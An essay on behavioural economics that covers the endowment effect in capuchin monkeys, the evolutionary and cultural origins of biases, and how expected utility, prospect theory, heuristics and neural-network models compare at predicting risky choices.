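Capuchin monkeys have evolved separately from humans for about 35 million years. In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught some to trade tokens for food and offered them a choice of two sellers. One seller showed one piece of apple and half the time added a second. The other showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave one and a half pieces on average, but the monkeys went to the first about 70% of the time, as if they disliked losing a piece they had seen. Their 2008 paper, *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, reported that the animals wanted much more than an equally good treat before they would give up one they owned.

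Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied in 2008 that the seller who took a piece away also took longer to hand over the food. When they made the delays equal, the preference disappeared. Results with other primates vary with the species and the object. According to the review in Apicella and colleagues' article, chimpanzees held on to food but not toys, and held on to tools only when they could use them at once to get food. Orangutans in one study showed no effect even for food.

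Even if monkeys reliably show a human bias, the two species may have inherited it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately, as the review *Nonhuman gamblers* points out. The capuchins had also spent a long time learning to trade with people, so they had some experience of markets. A negative finding can be more informative. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* reports that the animals did not come to prefer foods that cost more tokens, whereas people often think an expensive wine tastes better. People have probably learned that habit in shops, where price is usually some guide to quality.

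### Genes, culture and learning

Aumann says that rules arise "by learning or by evolution or by copying or whatever". The differences between these processes matter because each shapes behaviour towards a different result.

| Process | What it favours | Typical speed | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | Leaving more descendants | Many generations | The bias appears in all societies and in related species, without training |
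| Cultural evolution | Practices that people copy | Years to centuries | The bias differs between societies and changes with the social setting |
| Individual learning | Results that a person notices and likes | Minutes to years | The bias grows or fades with feedback |

In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues add thinking, childhood development and competition between firms to this list, and describe when each works. Learning, for example, needs feedback that is complete and honest as well as quick.

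By these standards, culture is the best-supported explanation of the endowment effect, at least in swapping experiments, though individual learning also plays a part. For the ultimatum game the evidence is mixed. Björn Wallace and colleagues (2007) compared identical and fraternal twins in Sweden and estimated that genes account for more than 40% of the differences in responders' behaviour. That estimate concerns differences between Swedes, so it cannot show that selection favoured rejecting offers. Differences between societies can be much larger. Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered only 26% on average and almost never refused an offer. He and his colleagues later found that the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half, because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

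Selection and social learning combine to shape behaviour. Selection may have given people the capacity to feel insulted, and their society then teaches them what counts as an insult. Cultural variation therefore refutes the claim that selection fixed the particular choice, but not the claim that the underlying mechanism evolved.

### When the unusual case becomes common

A mismatch occurs when a mechanism fails in conditions unlike those that shaped it. Aumann usually illustrates this with contrived experiments, which suggests that people rarely meet such conditions in daily life. But evolved rules are adapted to what was common in the past, which may not be what is common now. Suppose a rule gains 10 in the conditions that shaped it and loses 50 in others. It gains 7 on average if the other conditions make up 5% of cases, but loses 8 if they make up 30%. Aumann's own example of overeating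 in the United States fits this pattern, because most Americans can now get cheap food all day.

Firms can also create mismatches on purpose. Aumann's slides mention bees and orchids, a similar case in which some orchids attract male bees by imitating females, and the bees carry their pollen and get nothing in return. In *Economics Embracing our Warts and All Selves*, Skuse (2022) describes the 2022 Lindau meeting, where Aumann said that "behavioural economics is what makes mainstream economics work". Daniel McFadden, another Nobel laureate, then described sellers who offer a low first price for a subscription and make it hard to cancel.

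McFadden had also studied older Americans choosing among about 50 drug insurance plans under Medicare. About 90% kept their plan each year, even when their needs or the plan's costs had changed a lot, and he estimated that inattention raised their drug costs by about 20%. Sticking with what has worked is a sensible rule in most of life, but here it fails millions of people every year, in a real decision rather than a contrived experiment. Aumann's theory can explain where such a rule came from, but economists would still need to measure the mistakes to know how well people choose insurance.

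Aumann does not claim that people ought to follow their rules. He said in 2008 that he would advise the student in the ultimatum game to take the money, though he might not take it himself. So rule rationality gives no reason to treat a bias as a preference when judging what is good for someone.

### Can anything refute an adaptive story?

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that their colleagues could always invent a use for a trait, and invent another if the first explanation failed. Bhui and colleagues acknowledge the same concern about theories of human choice, that without clear constraints a theorist could describe any behaviour as optimal. Rule rationality is open to this objection because a theorist can say that the situation was unusual if a bias hurts people, and that the mind could not follow another rule if that rule would have done better.

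To test whether a bias is a good rule applied in an unusual case, researchers need to specify the usual situation and the possible rules before looking at the behaviour. John Anderson and Lael Schooler did this for memory in 1991. Behavioural economists often treat the heavy weight people give to recent events as an error, while Aumann defends it as a good rule. Anderson and Schooler measured how often a word that had appeared in a newspaper headline came up again after a given number of days. The chance fell quickly at first and then more slowly, closely matching the way people forget. If the chance had stayed level, the claim that forgetting suits the environment would have been wrong.

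Other adaptive explanations also make predictions that could prove false. If error management shapes judgement, a bias should shrink or reverse in areas of life where the error it avoids has long been the less harmful one. If people reject low offers to protect their reputation, those who live in small groups where everyone hears what the others do should reject them more often. The Machiguenga, who live in small, scattered settlements, almost never did, which is a problem for the simplest version of that account. If people overvalue what they own because their ancestors bargained, the remote Hadza should have done so too, but they did not.

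A defender can reply that the Hadza share almost everything and so have little use for bargaining. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the theory into one about what triggers attachment, which needs its own test. Researchers could study other societies that share as much as the Hadza but trade regularly with outsiders, and predict the result before running the experiment.

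## Which kind of model predicts choices best?

A theory is easier to test if its author has to predict a result in advance. Researchers now test models of choice this way, using expected utility, prospect theory, heuristics and neural networks to predict choices that were not used to build the models, and then comparing the errors.

### Comparing models fairly

A model with many adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of past choices, including their accidental features. Researchers usually guard against this with cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model to nine, measure its errors on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test.

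Some error always remains, because people who face the same gamble give different answers. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore measure a theory's completeness, the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

Suppose researchers ask people what a 10% chance of $100 is worth to them, and half say $16 and half say $24. A naive model predicts the average payoff, $10. It misses by $6 and by $14, so its average squared error is 116. The best single prediction is $20, which misses everyone by $4 and has an error of 16. A theory that predicts $17 misses by $1 and by $7, for an error of 25. Its completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the naive model that it achieves, is (116 − 25) / (116 − 16), or 91%. Most of the theory's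 remaining error comes from differences between people, which no theory can predict from the gamble alone.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 valuations that 179 students in Zurich gave to the same 50 lotteries. Expected utility was 11% complete and prospect theory was 95% complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports several other studies in which economic models were nearly complete, though machine learning might predict better with more data.

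A high score could also mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit anything. To check this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, invented 100 sets of random valuations for the 25 Zurich lotteries that involved gains. They required little more than that better lotteries get higher values. Then they fitted each theory to the invented data as well as the real data:

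| Theory | Completeness on real valuations | Average completeness on invented valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 18% | 19% |
| Prospect theory | 95% | 71% |
| Prospect theory with probability weighting only | 91% | 51% |

Expected utility fitted the students' choices no better than it fitted random data. Prospect theory fitted them better, but it could also have fitted a good deal of behaviour that nobody shows. The version that keeps the probability weights and drops the curved value function is a good compromise, since it gives up little accuracy and is much harder to fit to random data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter score, which averages over a theory's possible parameter values instead of using only the best-fitting ones, so a theory that also allows many bad predictions scores lower.

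### Prediction competitions

Cross-validation still lets a researcher try many models and report only the best. The organisers of a prediction competition prevent this by keeping the test results secret until every entry is in. Ido Erev and colleagues ran such a competition on risky choice in 2015. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* argues that these competitions can free a field from its habits, such as working mostly with variants of prospect theory, as researchers had done for decades.

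*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes the organisers' own entry, BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), which simulates 4,000 people. Each simulated person adds up the difference between the two gambles' average payoffs, the difference between the averages of a few imagined outcomes, and random noise. They imagine outcomes in four ways, one of which treats all outcomes as equally likely.

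A person can choose between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4. The gamble pays 3.2 on average, 0.2 more than the sure sum. But if they treat winning and losing as equally likely, they might imagine one of each, which averages 2, or 1 less than the sure sum. Adding the two differences gives −0.8 before the noise, so they will probably take the 3.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger contest, held in 2018. People faced each of 270 choice problems repeatedly, at first without feedback on the results and later with it. Teams received the data for 210 problems and had to predict how often people would choose each option in the other 60. Forty-six teams registered, and 20 models were submitted in time.

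The winning team gave BEAST's predictions and the psychological ideas behind it to a machine-learning algorithm that combines many small decision trees. A purely behavioural model built on BEAST came second and was almost as accurate. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th. Plonsky and colleagues also calculated how many people's choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choice better than each model did. The number was about 24 for the winner, 23 for the runner-up and 15 for the entry without theory.

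They then tested older models on the problems with stated odds, using only the choices people made before any feedback. Each model predicted the share of people choosing an option. BEAST's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was 10 percentage points. Prospect theory's was 14 points if the model allowed for some randomness in people's choices and 37 if it did not.

The priority heuristic, which Gigerenzer and two colleagues proposed in 2006, missed by 49 percentage points. It compares the gambles' worst outcomes, then the probabilities of those outcomes, then the best outcomes, and stops at the first difference that is large enough. It failed partly because it predicts that everyone will choose alike. If 60% of people take option A, a rule that predicts A for everyone is wrong by 40 points. The heuristic still came last when Plonsky and colleagues let a machine-learning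 algorithm correct its predictions. Its typical error was then 19 points, against 14 for prospect theory.

BEAST had an advantage because some of the organisers had helped to create it and the 2018 problems came from the same family as those of 2015. But it still had to predict results that nobody had seen when its creators published it.

Heuristics have done better at predicting how people play unfamiliar games. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the Level-1 rule, which treats the opponent as choosing at random, was 68% complete across 359 two-player games with three actions each, and 97% complete in games where the rule's choice was far ahead of the other actions. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* that a neural network trained on more than 90,000 decisions in 2,400 games could still predict choices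 better than the leading theories.

### Neural networks and thousands of gambles

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, thought machine learning had predicted risky choice poorly because the datasets were too small. They collected more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems. They also reduced the need for data by first training networks on artificial choices generated from existing theories.

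In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed 9,831 of these problems. They kept the structure of expected utility but, instead of assuming a formula for utility, let a neural network learn the function. They did the same for prospect theory, with a second network for the probability weights. Finally, they removed the structure and let a network predict choices from the full description of both gambles.

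Learned expected utility correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose in 81.4% of problems, learned prospect theory in 82.3% and the unconstrained network in 84.8%. The largest gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. When trained on only as much data as earlier studies had used, the networks usually predicted choices less well than theories devised by people. They did better than those theories as the data grew, so a theory that looks nearly complete in a small study may miss patterns that appear only with many different gambles.

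Peterson and colleagues also built a compromise, the mixture of theories. It contains two utility functions, one of them loss-averse, and two sets of probability weights, one of them plain probabilities. Networks take both gambles as input and determine how to combine these parts. The model predicted the majority's choice 84.2% of the time and needed less data than the unconstrained network. On this account, people behave roughly as expected utility predicts for some gambles and as prospect theory predicts for others.

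Learned models can also pick up quirks in their data. The online participants in this dataset often failed to pick a gamble that was clearly better than the alternative. The paper on dataset bias attributes this to careless choices, and finds that networks trained on laboratory choices predict differently from networks trained on the online choices. An updated study by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, tested the 2018 winner on two large datasets. It beat dozens of behavioural models, as well as neural networks trained on extensive data, and it also predicted choices well in new experiments.

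Other researchers have used machines to look for explanations. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a computer search to test formulas on the same online data, and found one that resembles prospect theory and predicted the majority's choice 82.4% of the time. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a language model to predict risky choices and give its reasoning. The model's explanations relied mostly on average payoffs and dislike of risk. Such explanations help the model to predict, but they are weak evidence about how people reason.

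### A small library of rules

*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) replaces utility with twelve fixed rules. One picks the gamble whose worst outcome is better, another compares the best outcomes, and a third compares the most likely outcomes. Others are based on the most striking difference between the gambles, or on avoiding regret or disappointment. Of the last two, one always picks the left gamble and the other always picks the right. Each rule picks a gamble or abstains, and the model predicts the share of people choosing left by adding up the weights of the rules that pick left.

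Suppose the left gamble is a sure 3 and the right one is an 80% chance of 4. The worst-outcome rule has a weight of 30%, the best-outcome and most-likely-outcome rules have 10% each, and "always left" and "always right" have 25% each. Only the worst-outcome rule and "always left" pick the left gamble, so the model predicts that 55% of people will take the 3. If a rule doesn't favour either gamble, the model divides that rule's weight among the others in proportion to their own weights. The weights also depend on the gambles. For example, rules based on regret get more weight when the two gambles are easy to compare.

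Seror trained this model and those of Peterson and colleagues on the online data, and then used them to predict the 2018 competition's gambles without any adjustment. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Model | New gambles from the online data | Gambles from the 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expected utility | 15 | 18 |
| Learned prospect theory | 14 | 18 |
| Unconstrained network | 12 | 13 |
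| Mixture of theories | 11 | 31 |
| Seror's rules | 11 | 12 |

In squared error, learned prospect theory closes only about 14% of the gap between learned expected utility and the mixture of theories, while the rules close 97%. Prospect theory's advantage was much larger in Zurich, where all the lotteries had two prizes and the rival was a one-parameter version of expected utility. Surprisingly, the mixture did far worse on the competition gambles than the simpler theories it contains. Someone else should repeat that test before anyone relies on it.

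The rules' success is less impressive than the table suggests, because "always left" and "always right" carry 54% of the weight. Seror reads this mainly as inattention, which is plausible for an online survey. But the weights of these two rules vary with the gambles, so together they can imitate a statistical formula, such as one in which the share choosing left rises with the left gamble's average payoff. Seror accepts that they may be compensating for the other rules' errors. Without these two rules, the typical error on the online data rises to about 14 points, roughly the same as learned prospect theory's. A standard machine-learning method that uses summary statistics of the gambles and no rules reduces the error to just under 10 points.

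In the model's favour, its rules could hardly fit the observed choices after Seror shuffled them at random among the gambles, whereas the mixture of theories fitted much of the shuffled data.

Seror's companion paper, *Decision Rules in Choice Under Risk* (2026), analyses the choices of 686 people from the 2018 data individually. Its method assigns a rule to each of a person's choices, using as few rules as possible. On average, a person's choices fit the equivalent of 1.8 equally used rules. This is weak evidence that people choose simply, because the figure cannot exceed 2, as "always left" and "always right" can together reproduce any sequence of choices. A more useful comparison is with shuffled versions of each person's choices, and 64% of people relied on fewer rules than such shuffling would plausibly produce.

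### Does a model have to describe the mind?

Gul and Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that economic models make claims only about choices, so brain scans can neither support nor refute them. Findings from psychology may suggest a model, but economists have to test it against choices. On this view, it would not matter if no rule in Seror's library matched anything in people's heads.

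Colin Camerer replied that economists once treated the firm as a black box that turned inputs into output, and learned a lot by studying what happened inside it. He expects data on response times, eye movements and brain activity to improve predictions of choice in the same way. An experiment he published with Eric Johnson and colleagues in 2002 shows how. Pairs of people bargained over $5, which shrank to $2.50 after one refused offer and to $1.25 after a second. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last round should offer $1.25 at the start. People offered more, either because they were being fair or because they did not look ahead.

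The choices alone could not show whether players made their first offers out of fairness or because they failed to reason backwards. But players had to open boxes on a screen to see the later sums, and some never did. When the researchers taught people to reason backwards, their offers fell towards the predicted one, which would be unexpected if the first offers had been due to fairness.

Gul and Pesendorfer's best answer is that economists who forecast sales or tax receipts seldom know where people were looking when they made their choices. The competitions partly support both sides. BEAST came from research on how people sample and learn, and it beat models that economists had derived from axioms, so ideas about mental processes can improve predictions. But no team needed data on mental processes to make its forecasts, and the winner was the model that best predicted observed choices.

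In 2010, Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that prospect theory is itself an as-if model, like Friedman's account of the expert billiard player. Someone who literally followed prospect theory would have to transform every payoff and probability before doing the sums that expected utility requires. They thought behavioural economists had added parameters to the old model to improve its fit, when they should have studied how people decide.

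Advocates of heuristics are right that few people do the sums in prospect theory. Its defenders can reply that its curves describe perception, which needs no deliberate calculation, and that heuristics need evidence too. Eric Johnson and colleagues (2008) recorded what people looked at while choosing between gambles. People often moved between a payoff and its own probability, as someone weighing the two would, and less often compared the gambles in the order that the priority heuristic implies. The heuristic therefore failed to describe how people chose, as well as forecasting their choices poorly.

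### Can utility maximisation fit anything?

Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, separates two claims that economists often treat as one. Experiments have refuted the claim that people maximise their monetary payoffs, but they cannot refute the claim that people maximise utility, because nobody can observe utility. A defender can always redescribe the options so that inconsistent choices look consistent. Hodgson writes utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what the person consumes and E is everything else in the surroundings. Since E is never exactly the same twice, no two choices can be inconsistent. He argues that the theory explains no event because it can fit every event.

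Not all of his examples work. He suggests that a defender could explain why someone takes a sure $10 over a 2% chance of $1,000 by adding a dislike of risky, unlikely prospects. The defender doesn't need to add this, because a person whose utility is the square root of money gets a utility of 3.2 from the sure sum and an expected utility of 0.6 from the gamble. He also concedes that the claim could be false, since people might not be maximising anything, and that a framework nobody can refute may still be useful.

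The best reply is that economists test specific versions of the theory. Newton's second law also fits any motion until someone states the forces, so physicists test it together with a claim about those forces. An economist who states what people care about and, like Becker, assumes stable tastes makes predictions that can fail, as the one-parameter version of expected utility did in Zurich. Excuses also don't help in predicting new choices, since a defender who explains each inconsistent choice by a change in E still can't predict the next one.

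Hodgson is still right that successful predictions owe much to the added assumptions. His complaint applies at least as strongly to theories that reject utility. Seror's library can also account for any record of choices, which is the reason for the comparison with shuffled data.
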